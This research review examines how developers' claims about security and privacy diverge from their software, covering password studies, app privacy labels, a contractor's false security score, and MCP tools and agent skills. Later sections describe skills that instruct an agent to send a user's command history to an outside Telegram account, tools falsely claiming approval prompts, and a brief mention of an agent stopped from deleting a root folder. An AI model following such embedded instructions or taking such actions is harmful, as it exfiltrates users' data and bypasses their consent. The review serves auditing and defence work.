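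Developers seem to make some allowance for security flaws they may have missed. Those in the Gemini experiment rated how well their code worked at between 6.3 and 6.8, about a point higher than they rated its security. But a one-point difference looks small for code that met only about two of the five security criteria.

A third source of error is trust in a library or supplier, which is harder to criticise because it is often justified. One student could not explain hashing or salting but scored six by using the password tool in the Spring framework. The freelancer who assumed that the database had encrypted the passwords reasoned similarly but was wrong. Another developer said of Gemini, "it is their paid version, so it must generate good code, right?" Libraries can only help if developers use the relevant part. Every password tool that Naiakshina and colleagues found in web frameworks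 was opt-in, as are about half of the confirmed mechanisms in agent harnesses. A builder who names a well-known framework therefore hasn't shown that its guardrails are on.

Finally, people may describe what they intend to do, or would like to think they would do, instead of what they did. The experiment by Yardim and colleagues offers a test of this. Of the 40 freelancers who were told to store passwords securely, 31 (78%) said they would have done so without the instruction. Of the 40 who received no such instruction, only six (15%) protected the passwords in their first submission, and four of those met the industry standard. The groups were assigned at random, so a real difference in carefulness is unlikely to explain much of the gap. The 31 may have been sincere, because once somebody has mentioned secure storage, it is hard to imagine having overlooked it. An agent builder who says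 "we always require approval for payments" may likewise be describing the team's policy rather than what its code does.

### Developers also misjudge their own working time

Developers also misjudge their own work in areas other than security. In *Developer Testing in the IDE*, Beller and colleagues recorded how 2,443 software engineers used their programming tools over two and a half years. Developers thought they spent about half their time on testing, but the records showed about a quarter.

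METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a similar error in a 2025 trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. It randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to either allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

In February 2026, METR reported that AI was probably speeding developers up by then. It estimated that developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. METR considered the new data unreliable, partly because some developers declined to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The update doesn't change the finding that developers in the first trial misjudged work they had just done, on projects they knew well.

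### Do these results apply to production teams?

Companies probably do better than the people in these experiments. They have code reviews, and some have security staff, like those who stopped an IBM agent from deleting a root folder. Their developers know the codebase and would suffer the consequences of a failure. One professional in the study by Bappy and colleagues was satisfied with the AI's output but added that "in actual job life, I wouldn't be". The better results of the company developers in the password studies also support this expectation.

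The main evidence on the other side is that the freelancers, who believed the job was real, did no better than students. Similar flaws are also common in released software. Egele and colleagues examined more than 11,000 Android apps that used cryptography and found at least one of six common errors in 88% of them. We can't tell from the code alone how many of the developers were wrong about its security, but the figure makes it hard to argue that review and real customers remove most of the mistakes seen in the laboratory.

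In some respects, participants in the experiments had an easier task than a builder interviewed about an agent. They judged a short piece of code they had finished within the past few hours, and in the cryptography study they could see it as they answered. An agent builder usually speaks from memory about a much larger system, parts of which other teams wrote and may have changed since. If an AI assistant wrote the code, perhaps nobody has read it closely. Published declarations such as privacy labels and compliance scores can add errors, because the person completing the form may know the software only secondhand.

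Developers are probably more accurate about a single feature, such as "the agent asks before it deletes a file", than about "my code is secure", which is a judgement about everything that could go wrong. In the first password study, no student who had left passwords unprotected thought that the storage was secure, and all three errors concerned protection that existed but was too weak. The freelancers who trusted Base64 were exceptions, because they believed in protection that did not exist. If agent builders are similar, they will usually be right that a guardrail is present, and wrong more often about whether it covers every route to an action and stops it. This is a guess from small samples, but it suggests that interviewers should focus mostly on those last two questions.

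Precise questions may also lead developers to correct some errors immediately. In the 2024 experiment, one message asking for secure storage led 35 of 41 developers to change their code, though many of the changes were inadequate. An interviewer who asks an agent builder "what happens if the model deletes the file through the shell?" might similarly prompt the builder to check.

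## How often do published security and privacy declarations disagree with the software?

Mobile apps provide most of the evidence, because developers must publish what data their apps collect and researchers can watch what the apps send. When researchers ran 5,102 iPhone apps, 67% had a privacy label that did not match their behaviour. In a similar test of 13,796 Android apps, 42% sent data that their privacy policies did not mention or ruled out. Only 5% did something that their policies ruled out, so the rate depends heavily on what counts as a disagreement. Evidence on companies' self-reported security scores is thinner, but one US defence contractor reported a score 246 points too high.

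### Developers filling in privacy labels

Apple introduced privacy labels in December 2020, and developers must complete one before releasing or updating an app. The label states which types of data the app collects, what the developer uses them for, and whether the developer links them to the user's identity or uses them for tracking. Developers fill in a web form, and Apple publishes their answers in the App Store without checking them.

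Li, Reiman and colleagues watched 12 developers fill out a copy of Apple's privacy label form for apps they had worked on (*Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels*, 2022). An interviewer then reviewed the answers with each developer, asked which outside libraries the app used and showed them Apple's definitions. Nine of the 12 had made errors, and seven of those nine confirmed and fixed errors during the interview. Eight of the apps already had a published label, and six of those labels differed from the developer's new one.

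The researchers did not inspect the apps' code or network traffic, so they could find only the errors that came up in conversation. Some participants also said they had taken more care than they would at work. Both points suggest that the true number of errors was higher, although a sample of 12 is too small to give a reliable rate.

Many of the errors came from misunderstanding Apple's definitions. Apple treats data as linked to a user if the developer stores it alongside something that identifies the person. The researchers showed seven participants a table containing a user ID, a phone number and the date of the last login, and only two recognized that all three count as linked. Others thought "tracking" meant following someone's location, so they declared tracking that their apps didn't do. Apple uses the word only for certain kinds of advertising and for sharing data with data brokers.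 One developer was surprised to learn this definition, though the form had displayed it earlier in the session.

Six participants overlooked data collected by outside libraries, such as those for analytics or social media. The suppliers of several popular libraries had written guides to completing the label, but none of the participants who used these libraries had consulted one. One developer said the app did not keep users' searches, then remembered that it did, and had also forgotten to update the published label after the app began collecting contacts. Another was responsible for an app's label but did not know how the research team used the data it received.

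These developers mostly wanted their labels to be accurate, and several declared too much when they were unsure. One of the researchers later wrote in Communications of the ACM that some developers may misrepresent their practices on purpose, but even those who try to be accurate have trouble.

### Privacy labels compared with what iPhone apps send

In *Lalaine* (2022), Xiao, Li and colleagues compared labels with behaviour on a much larger scale. Their system installed each app on an iPhone modified to allow monitoring, then tapped through the app's screens for three minutes while recording two things: the sensitive values the app requested from the phone, such as the advertising identifier, and everything the app sent over the network. If a value appeared in both records, the app had collected it. The system also searched the traffic for telltale field names and used a trained classifier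 to infer why the app collected each item.

Xiao and colleagues counted a mismatch if the label left out a type of data, gave the wrong purposes for it or gave only some of the purposes. Of the 5,102 apps they tested fully, 3,423 (67%) had at least one mismatch. In 3,281 apps (64%), the label left out data, so only 142 apps were counted because of purposes alone. Developers most often omitted technical information about the device, such as its screen size and software version. This can help to identify a user, but most people would probably worry more about an undeclared location or phone number.

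To check the system, four students explored 81 apps by hand and found 122 mismatches in 64 of them (79%). On the same apps, the system reported 75 mismatches in 49 apps (60%), and about 89% of its reports were correct. Some false alarms concerned data sent to Apple, which developers don't have to declare, and in others the system had misjudged what the data was for. The system missed far more mismatches than it wrongly reported, mainly because it could not log in to many apps or reach all their screens. The 67% figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for apps like these.

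Xiao and colleagues collected 366,685 apps but could run only a small share of them. They chose from apps whose code requested sensitive data and apps whose labels conflicted with their privacy policies. Both groups seem more likely than average to have faulty labels, so the result is not an estimate for the whole App Store.

Some of the errors began with library suppliers. Of the 30 most popular libraries in the collection, 18 came with a guide to completing the label, and 14 of those guides were incomplete, wrong or vague. For instance, the analytics library Flurry collected precise locations from 76 apps, but its guide did not tell developers to declare location, so a developer who followed it would have published a false label.

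Other errors are harder to blame on a supplier. Mismatches in 250 apps involved OneSignal, a messaging service that receives user information when the developer's own code passes it on. A trade union's app sent its members' social security numbers and employee IDs to OneSignal without disclosing this on its label. The person who completed the label may not have written the code that sent this data. Some app owners don't write any code. The app-building company Appy Pie had generated 15 of the apps with mismatches, and all 15 were labeled as collecting no data.

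### Privacy policies compared with what Android apps do

A privacy policy is harder to check than a label because it is written in ordinary prose. For *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2020), Andow, Mahmud and colleagues built PoliCheck, a program that extracts statements about data from an app's privacy policy and compares them with the app's traffic. They used records from a modified version of Android that logged each app's access to sensitive data while another program operated the app. They defined a data flow as a type of data paired with a recipient, such as a phone's serial number going to an advertising company. They found 45,603 flows across 13,796 apps.

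PoliCheck distinguishes data flows that an app's privacy policy doesn't mention from those the policy says don't happen. For example, the policy for a Furby game promised that the publisher's apps "do not send the device ID or IP address" to anyone, but the game sent a device identifier to Unity, which makes its game engine. Andow and colleagues found at least one such contradiction in 719 apps (5.2%), and at least one contradiction or omission in 42.4%.

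The contradiction results are more reliable than the omission results. When the researchers read a sample of policies themselves, they confirmed 35 of the 38 contradictions they could judge, but only 18 of the 25 omissions. In most of the false alarms, the policy disclosed the practice across several sentences that PoliCheck failed to connect. PoliCheck classed about 32% of all flows as omissions. If only 18 in 25 of these were real, the true figure would be about 23%, though a check of 25 cases leaves a wide margin of error. Andow and colleagues describe the 42.4% as an upper figure ("up to").

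The 5.2% figure, however, makes denials look more trustworthy than they are. An app can contradict its policy only if the policy denies something, and the program found a denial in only 4,299 of the policies. The 719 apps are 17% of that group. For someone who reads "we do not share your data", the 17% is more relevant, because the 5.2% includes thousands of apps whose developers made no such promise.

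*MAPS* (2019), by Zimmeck, Story and colleagues, covered far more apps with a method that took less work per app. It examined the code of 1,035,853 free Android apps without running them, looking for system functions and libraries that give access to personal data. Machine-learning classifiers then checked whether each app's policy described the practices found in the code. The study found at least one possible problem involving location in 12.1% of the apps.

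Zimmeck and colleagues rightly call these "potential compliance issues". An app may contain code that never runs, and Andow and colleagues point out that some advertising libraries collect location only if the developer turns this on in the supplier's online settings. Privacy policies are also ambiguous, even to lawyers. When a lawyer and two law students labelled the same policies, their agreement averaged 0.78, where 1 is perfect and the researchers regarded anything above 0.8 as good. The 12.1% may therefore include many false alarms. But it covers only one kind of data, so it doesn't measure how many apps had a problem of any kind.

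### Labels that developers rarely revisit

Labels can also go out of date. In *Because I didn’t touch these and even don’t know why I should*, Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues (2026) tracked the labels of 926,240 iPhone apps from July 2021 to October 2024. Developers changed the labels of 51,364 apps, or less than 6%. An unchanged label may still be accurate, because some apps collect the same data for years and others collect none.

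The researchers also emailed 7,000 developers, received 128 replies and interviewed 19 of the respondents. Almost all the interviewees were confident that their labels matched what their apps did, but most had no formal way of checking. One said that once Apple had approved an app, "we just assume it's good to go". Most respondents worked alone or for small companies, and developers with something to hide would have had little reason to reply.

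When developers did change a label, the new one usually declared more data collection. In 14,056 cases they removed the declaration "Data Not Collected". Some of these apps had probably started collecting data, while others had been doing so all along. Alsahdi and colleagues can't tell which, because they did not observe the apps' behaviour. They also compared the labels with privacy policies and found that the changes made little overall difference to how well the two matched. The new label's main categories were closer to the policy in 11,596 apps and further from it in 9,942.

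Privacy policies are a poor standard for judging labels. Alsahdi and colleagues cite *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) for the finding that 97% of apps labelled "Data Not Collected" had a policy indicating otherwise. Some of those labels may still be accurate, because a policy can be too broad. One interviewee used a single policy for all of their games, and another had a policy that mentioned things the company might do in future. When a label and a policy disagree, at least one needs correcting, but finding out which requires checking the software.

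Pressure from Apple may have prompted some corrections. In 2023 Apple announced "privacy manifests", files that help developers see what data their libraries use. Between May 2023 and January 2024, the share of apps whose labels had ever changed rose from 2.9% to 5.2%. The timing doesn't prove the announcements caused the increase, but one developer said a privacy report from Apple's programming software had helped correct a label.

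### A defence contractor's security score

Companies sometimes have to rate their own security as well. US defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must follow the 110 security requirements in NIST Special Publication 800-171 and report a score to the Defense Department. A company that meets every requirement scores 110. It loses one, three or five points for most requirements it fails, so the lowest possible score is −203.

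MORSECORP, a contractor to the US Army and Air Force, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. According to the Justice Department, an outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was −142. Each unmet requirement deducts at most five points, so a score that low means the company had failed at least 51 of the 110 requirements, while a score of 104 implies no more than about six failures. MORSECORP did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

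In March 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which penalises those who knowingly submit false claims for government money. Besides the score, the allegations included failing to implement all the required controls between January 2018 and February 2023, according to Saul Ewing's *Cybersecurity Failures Lead to False Claims Act Case Against Government Contractor*. For the first three of those years, MORSECORP also had no consolidated written security plan.

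The reported score may have been a mistake at first, but after July 2022 the company knew about the consultant's result and left the old score in place. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the case as the first False Claims Act settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its own score promptly after a third party found a lower one.

MORSECORP's own head of security brought the case, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. That person received $851,000 of the settlement as a whistleblower reward, according to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program*. At least one senior employee was therefore willing to dispute the company's account of its security. A researcher who interviewed that person in confidence might have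 heard something quite different from the official score.

Prosecuted cases like MORSECORP's are not typical. The settlement was only the ninth under a Justice Department initiative that began in 2021, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). Such cases depend on somebody noticing the problem, having evidence and being willing to report it, and prosecutors are more likely to pursue large errors than small ones. The MORSECORP case shows that a formal score can be badly wrong for more than two years even when the company faces legal penalties for misreporting, but it doesn't show how many other contractors' scores are wrong. To estimate that number, government assessors would need to score a random sample of contractors and compare the results with what each had reported.

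### Why the rates differ so much

The reported rate of disagreement depends most on how a mismatch is defined. Andow and colleagues published enough detail to apply several definitions to the same 45,603 data flows. The counts below come from their program and include its false alarms.

| What counts as a mismatch | Flows | Share of all flows |
|---|---|---|
| The policy rules out the flow | 1,930 | 4% |
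| The policy doesn't cover this type of data at all | 2,087 | 5% |
| The policy omits or rules out this recipient getting this data | 16,339 | 36% |
| The same, or the policy contradicts itself about the flow | 19,802 | 43% |
| The policy doesn't name both the exact data and the exact recipient | 45,380 | Over 99% |

The jump from 5% to 36% comes largely from whether a statement about what "we" collect also covers data sent to other companies. Suppose a policy contains the sentence "we collect device identifiers" and the app sends those identifiers to an advertising company. Under the looser definition, the policy covers this data, but under the stricter one it has an omission, because "we" doesn't include the advertiser. The stricter reading seems fairer to users, who would want to know that another company receives their data. If the definition were so strict that it required exact names,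 nearly every policy would fail, including many that give readers a reasonable idea of what happens.

A platform's own definitions can also make an accurate declaration look false. One developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed had labelled an app "Data Not Collected" and got a bad review from a user who complained that it collected IP addresses. The app used the addresses to answer requests but did not store them, which Apple doesn't count as collection.

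Omissions are closer to the non-disclosure that the AI Agent Index measures, while contradictions are false claims, so the contradictions are the app result most comparable to the folder company's false promise about deletions. Of the apps whose policies contained denials, 17% contradicted at least one. But most of those contradictions involved data going to outside companies, which a developer can easily overlook, so the figure may not apply to a guardrail that the builder wrote.

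The choice of which products to include can change a rate as much as the definition of a mismatch. Andow and colleagues excluded 23,488 apps because their tests had not detected them sending any sensitive data. This makes sense for a study of disclosure, since an app that sends no such data has nothing to disclose. But counting those apps as having no mismatch would have lowered the headline figure from 42% to about 16%. The 16% figure is closer to the chance that a randomly chosen app has a detected mismatch, while 42% is closer to the chance for an app known to send sensitive data.

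The reported error rate also depends on whether a study counts statements or whole products. Suppose 100 products each come with 20 statements about security, and 5% of the 2,000 statements are false. If the false statements are distributed at random, the chance that all 20 of a product's statements are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so about 64 products will have at least one false statement. It would be accurate to report either that 95% of statements were true or that nearly two-thirds of products had at least one false statement.

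The share of products with at least one false statement also depends on how the errors are distributed. If each product had one false statement, the share would be 100%. If five companies had made only false statements and the others had made none, it would be 5%. The rate per statement is the same in all three cases.

Errors seem to cluster in the same apps. The Android apps had an average of 3.3 data flows each, and PoliCheck classed 36% of flows as omitted or contradicted. If those flows had been spread randomly across the apps, about three-quarters of the apps would have had at least one, but only 42% did. A likely reason is that a single gap in a policy, such as a missing paragraph about advertisers, affects every flow to an advertiser. Estimating the share of products with errors from the share of statements that are wrong, as if errors were independent, may therefore give a figure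 that is much too high. The same caution applies to MCP servers that offer many tools.

False scores like MORSECORP's can also differ in how wrong they are, because each score sums up 110 separate requirements. A contractor that reported 104 when its true score was 103 would also have made a false declaration, and a study that counted only whether scores matched would treat it the same as MORSECORP. The study would also need to report how large the errors were and which requirements the companies had failed.

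## How often do agent tools and skills do something their descriptions do not say?

Shi and colleagues found that the description did not match the code in about one in nine of the MCP tools they checked. Studies of skills report problem rates from about 10% to 59%, but they measure different things. Many of the mismatches are unrelated to guardrails, and none of these studies measured how often the code lacks a safeguard that the description says it has.

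### Why agents depend on descriptions

An agent's model chooses tools by their descriptions, without seeing the code. Shi and colleagues point out that people can sometimes make up for a bad description with experience or common sense, but an agent acts on it directly.

Descriptions also influence which tools agents use. In *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model choosing among servers that did the same thing picked the one whose description met the study's quality standard 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Developers who want agents to use their tools therefore have a reason to make the descriptions attractive, and MCP has no built-in check on whether they are true. But many developers seem to give descriptions little attention. Of the 10,831 servers in the study, 3,449 had descriptions that gave the wrong meaning for an input.

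### What counts as an inconsistency

Shi and colleagues compare descriptions with code in two respects: the functions a tool performs (F) and its side effects (E), such as changing a file or sending data elsewhere. In simplified notation, a tool has a description-code inconsistency if

F(description) ≠ F(code), or E(code) ⊄ E(description),

where ⊄ means "is not contained in". The functions must match exactly, so a description fails if it promises too much or leaves something out. Side effects count only if the author did not disclose them. A tool whose description warns that it writes a log file, but which never does so, would pass this part of the test. A promised safety check is a function, so a description that promises one the code lacks would fail.

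The definition covers seven subtypes, and the study includes a real example of each.

| Subtype | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed function | The code lacks something the author promised | A tool for running database queries "safely" accepts any command without checking it |
| Undeclared function | The code does something extra | A tool for echoing a message adds a secret key to its reply |
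| Misclaimed function | The code does a different task | A "weather forecast" tool looks up exchange rates |
| Ambiguous function | The description is too vague to pin down | "Process some data" turns out to mean filling in a fixed sentence |
| State mutation | The tool makes an undisclosed lasting change | A tool for saving code also makes the file executable |
| Resource overconsumption | The tool uses resources without warning | A document reader leaves extra files on the disk each time it runs |
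| Data leakage | The tool sends sensitive data out without saying so | A "local" PDF converter uploads the file to an outside service |

A tool can belong to more than one subtype. The echo tool, for example, also leaks data.

### How the detector works

Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker to find these inconsistencies. It starts by searching a server's source code for the four usual ways of registering a tool in Python. Some developers write a tool's description specifically for the model, while others let the MCP toolkit take it from the function's docstring, a note at the top of the function that explains it to other programmers.

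DCIChecker then collects the code behind each tool. It starts with the first function the tool calls and follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It ignores routine libraries, such as those for math, and separately lists calls that could have side effects, such as network requests and file deletions.

Next, DCIChecker gives the description and the code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and prompts it twice, once to check that they are consistent and once to look for inconsistencies. If both answers give the same label, including the subtype, DCIChecker accepts that label. If they differ, it shows the model both explanations in a third prompt and asks it to decide.

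The measured rate of inconsistent tools depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. The researchers checked 400 real tools by hand and found 197 inconsistent ones. The first prompt caught only 47% of these. The second caught all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged were consistent. The two prompts disagreed on 38% of the tools.

With all three prompts, DCIChecker made few mistakes. It had flagged 200 of the 400 tools and passed the other 200. Eight of the flagged tools matched their descriptions, and five of the passed tools did not. Because DCIChecker passed far more tools than it flagged in the full study, the true rate of inconsistency is probably somewhat higher than it reported. It was weakest on vague descriptions. In a separate test with artificial examples, it caught all 40 overclaims but only 26 of 40 ambiguous descriptions.

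Security scanners did much worse than DCIChecker on the 197 inconsistent tools. Snyk's Agent Scan flagged 50, and Semgrep, a general code scanner, flagged five. The comparison favours DCIChecker, because 192 of the 197 were found through its own flags. Still, these scanners look for vulnerabilities and attacks, so a clean result is weak evidence that a tool's description is accurate.

### Results for 2,214 servers

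Shi and colleagues extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers, of which 2,170 had no description. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the other 17,030 as inconsistent. That is 11.2% of the tools with descriptions and 9.93% of all the tools. The 11.2% figure is a better measure of how often descriptions are wrong, because the lower figure counts tools without descriptions as if they had no problem.

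Overclaimed functionality was the largest subtype, at 35.4% of cases, or about 675 tools. Shi and colleagues suggest that many of these descriptions advertise capabilities the developer planned but never added.

Of the servers studied, 775 (35%) had at least one tool that was inconsistent with its description. But 183 servers (8.27% of all servers) had three or more such tools and accounted for 60.3% of all cases. When a server had several inconsistent tools, they tended to be wrong in the same way, perhaps because the developer had reused a template. Finding one bad description on a server is therefore a reason to check its other tools.

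### How many of the mismatches concern safety?

The study does not answer this directly. It divides the cases mainly into mismatched functions (75.2%, about 1,434 tools) and undeclared side effects (24.8%, about 473 tools). Its examples show that this division does not separate safety problems from ordinary bugs.

One tool submits orders to the MAX exchange. Its description includes "A confirmation prompt requires explicit user approval before execution", but the code submits the order immediately. This is a real equivalent of the folder company's false promise about deletions, and Shi and colleagues classify it partly as overclaimed functionality. The functional mismatch in the "safe" database tool also clearly affects safety. A document reader that leaves a few extra files on the disk has an undeclared side effect, but it seems unlikely to hurt anyone.

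The number of cases that matter for safety could therefore be well above or below 473. To measure false claims about guardrails, somebody would need to find what share of the descriptions that promise a safeguard are untrue, as with the denials in Android apps' privacy policies.

### Labels for read-only and destructive tools

MCP also has a more structured way to describe a tool's risks. A server's author can add annotations, which are optional labels with a value of true or false. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the four standard ones:

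- "readOnlyHint" means that the tool only reads data.
- "destructiveHint" means that it performs irreversible actions.
- "idempotentHint" means that repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect.
- "openWorldHint" means that the tool interacts with outside services, for example by sending an email.

The guide recommends that a host, the application that runs the model and forwards its tool calls, ask the user before making a destructive call. The host may let read-only calls through without asking.

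Many developers leave these labels out. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly sampled 400 servers from the official registry, limited to those that users install through npm, a JavaScript package service, and run on their own machines. The 195 servers that started successfully offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations. The figure was 41.5% in a hand-picked set of well-known servers, so a study of popular servers would have overstated how common annotations are. Of the 194 working servers that offered any tools, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. This suggests that the choice is made once for a whole project, either by the developers or through the software they use.

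Leaving out an annotation is different from making a false statement. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the MCP specification treats a tool without annotations as destructive. A host that followed this rule would ask for confirmation too often, which is safer than asking too rarely. Under the specification, hosts should also not trust annotations unless they trust the server, because an author can label a dangerous tool as harmless.

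Most hosts seem to ignore the label that marks a tool as destructive. Yao and colleagues traced how 41 popular open-source hosts and agent development kits handle an ordinary tool call by default. In 39 of them, the label changed nothing, because the software either prompted the user with or without it or did not prompt at all. Labeling a delete tool as destructive may therefore give most users no extra protection.

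A destructive tool labeled as safe is more worrying. Yao and colleagues used a sample of 1,000 code repositories to estimate what share of destructive tools would run without approval if every host asked for approval of all tools except those labeled "read-only" or "non-destructive". About 5% of the destructive tools in their main sample would, because they had such a label and the server did not ask for confirmation either. Adding tools that their search program had missed raised the figure to at least 10.6%.

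These figures may be the closest available to a rate of false safety declarations, though they cover declarations about how dangerous a tool is, not about guardrails. They also depend on a broad definition of "destructive" that includes sending messages. A developer who labelled an email tool "non-destructive" might reasonably think the label was accurate.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, studied 98,291 tools on hosted servers, which people reach over the internet. They found the annotation fields in wide use, so the 58.8% omission rate may not apply to these servers. But the annotations can't express much, so even a fully annotated tool could leave an agent without information it needs. For example, a "destructive" label on a flight-booking tool doesn't show whether the agent can cancel the booking and get the money back.

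### Skills that do more than the user asked

Even a skill with an accurate description can do more than the user asked. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether skills take actions beyond the user's current request. In one example, a skill records periods of focused work and turns them into a chart. When a user asks to see the chart for the past week, the skill also instructs the agent to collect network settings and the user's command history and send them, along with the report, to an outside Telegram account.

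Wu and colleagues count an action as excessive if the user's request does not authorise it, or if the agent can complete the task without it. Whether an action is excessive therefore depends on the request. Sending the chart to Telegram would have been acceptable if the user had asked for it.

Their program first looked for actions that seemed to go beyond a skill's stated purpose, or that would be acceptable for some requests but not others. It found such actions in 8,328 of 68,312 skills. A model then wrote user requests that should trigger each action, and the program ran the skill twice in an isolated environment, once normally and once with the action removed. A model judged whether the request had authorised the action and whether the task still succeeded without it. This confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 skills, or 9.6% of the total. The researchers checked 300 of the confirmed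 skills by hand and estimated that about 94% of the findings were correct.

The test runs give stronger evidence about behaviour than reading code alone would. However, the program did not run skills that passed the first screen. The requests also came from a model, so real users might trigger the excessive actions more or less often. Written instructions caused excessive actions in 5,541 skills and code caused them in 1,498 (some skills are in both groups), so an auditor who reviewed only the code would have missed most of the affected skills.

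Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillPrivus*, studied how skills handle personal data, without running them. A model listed each operation on personal data, such as reading or sending it, and assessed whether the operation fit the skill's stated purpose and normal expectations of privacy. Of 563 skills that handled personal data, 307 (54.5%) had at least one operation that the model classified as inappropriate. One skill offered to let users "talk to" their Apple Health data but sent their health questions to a company its description did not name.

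Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that install-time descriptions understated what 54.5% of these skills do. Their method does not fully support this conclusion, because an operation could fail the test even if the skill's author had disclosed it. Some of their judgements also seem strict, such as faulting a Zoom skill for summarising recordings when its description mentioned only accessing them.

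Three annotators judged whether 311 operations were inappropriate, and the model agreed with them on 83.2% of those they could resolve. But most operations were acceptable, so a judge who rarely objected would also have agreed with them often. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was only 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa among the annotators was somewhat higher, at 0.48, which suggests that the question is hard to answer consistently.

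### A permission list that does not restrict anything

A skill's author can list tools in a field called "allowed-tools". Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Maliciousness* that this field pre-approves tools. In at least one major agent, it lets the agent use the listed tools without asking the user, and every other tool remains available. Someone reading the field's name might instead assume that the agent can use only the listed tools while following the skill.

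Pandey and colleagues examined skills from two marketplaces. Of the 6,061 skills with readable settings, only 770 (12.7%) listed any tools. The researchers compared these lists with the capabilities that a model inferred from each skill's files, such as running shell commands or using the network. The list left out a capability in 457 cases (59%) and included something the skill did not appear to need in 304 (39%). Some lists had both problems, and 166 (22%) matched the inferred capabilities.

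The specification does not ask for a complete list of what a skill can do, so the 59% of permission declarations that leave something out are not necessarily false. An author who pre-approves reading files but not using the shell may have made the more careful choice, since the agent can still ask before it runs a command. The 39% figure seems more worrying, because each unnecessary tool on a list can remove an approval prompt without benefiting the user.

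The researchers also ran almost every skill once in a sandbox. Among those that listed tools, 91 used at least one of the capabilities in the comparison, and 54 of those used one that their list left out. For most skills, the researchers did not also run the agent without the skill, so some of this activity may have been the agent's normal behaviour. Three of the five authors work for Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and nobody outside the company has evaluated it.

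### Why these rates cannot be combined

The studies differ in what they compare and in which tools or skills they count.

| Study | What the researchers checked | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Whether the description matches the code | Tools with usable descriptions | 11.2% |
| Afsar | Whether safety annotations are missing | Tools on servers that started | 58.8% |
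| Wu and colleagues | Whether actions exceed the user's request | Skills | 9.6% |
| Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues | Whether data use suits the purpose and privacy norms | Skills that handle personal data | 54.5% |
| Pandey and colleagues | Whether a list of pre-approved tools leaves out a capability | Skills that pre-approve any tool | 59% |

The rates of 11.2% and 9.6% are close only by coincidence, because they measure different things. A tool with a false description may do nothing beyond the user's request, and a skill that sends reports to Telegram may disclose that openly. The choice of denominator can also change a rate greatly. The 457 skills with incomplete lists are 59% of those that listed any tools but only 7.5% of those with readable settings. Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues flagged 54.5% of skills but only 9.7% of the data operations in them. The three studies of skills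 drew on some of the same marketplaces, so they may have counted some of the same skills.

Of these studies, the one by Shi and colleagues comes closest to measuring false descriptions, but it includes only MCP servers written in Python with public code. Python accounts for nearly 40% of working servers. When Afsar counted the servers in the official registry in August 2026, about half were available only as hosted services. Companies don't have to publish the code for these services, and even if they do, outsiders can't easily confirm that the hosted version runs the same code.

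Shi and colleagues also read code without running it, so they could have flagged a function that never runs in practice, or missed behaviour that depends on a setting or an outside service. Their rate gives every published tool equal weight, however many people use it. Some of the tools may not work, given that more than a third of the servers in Afsar's sample failed to start even though they did not appear to need a password or key.

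Language models produced most of the labels in the studies of descriptions and skills. These models were older than the best ones available in late 2026, and a newer model might make fewer mistakes about what code does. But it would not settle whether a description is too vague or a use of data is inappropriate, because people disagree about those too.

### Tool descriptions and answers about guardrails

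The 11.2% figure is not an estimate of how often agent builders misreport their guardrails. Authors write tool descriptions so that a model will call the right tool with the right inputs, and safety may never come up. If the description comes from a docstring, the author may not have been thinking about agents. By contrast, a builder asked in an interview "does the agent get approval before it places an order?" has to think about that safeguard and can admit to being unsure.

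This could make interview answers more accurate than tool descriptions. But a description usually covers one function, and its author can read the code while writing, whereas builders in interviews usually speak from memory.

An error in a tool's description can also end up in a builder's report. Suppose a company connects its agent to the tool that submits orders to the MAX exchange. The lead developer reads the description and tells an interviewer that the agent asks for approval before it places an order. The developer believes this, much as app developers believed a faulty guide from the analytics supplier Flurry. An auditor who read only the company's own code would not find the problem, because the approval step is missing from a tool that somebody else wrote.

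## Which guardrails are in agent code, and do they work when switched on?

Most open-source agents that can run commands have some kind of approval control, and about seven in ten have a sandbox. Roughly half of the guardrails that researchers could confirm in coding harnesses are on by default. Switching a guardrail on can make a large difference, but the same type may stop every attack in one product and almost none in another.

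### What 157 open-source projects contain

For their review, Dai and colleagues searched GitHub for terms such as "AI agent" and "browser agent", then added projects from curated lists. They kept projects with at least 100 stars (a rough sign of popularity) in May 2026 that used a language model and let it act through at least one channel, such as a shell or a browser. Nearly half of the 157 projects were for coding or software engineering. The rest included personal assistants, research tools and browser agents.

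The reviewers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests, and based every label on something visible in the repository. They recorded an agent's capabilities, such as shell access, separately from its safeguards, such as a sandbox around the shell.

| What the agent can reach | Projects | Approval or authorisation | Sandbox or isolation | Permission rules | Protection of secrets |
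|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 148 | 92.6% | 69.6% | 66.2% | 63.5% |
| Files | 153 | Not reported | 69.9% | 66.0% | 64.1% |
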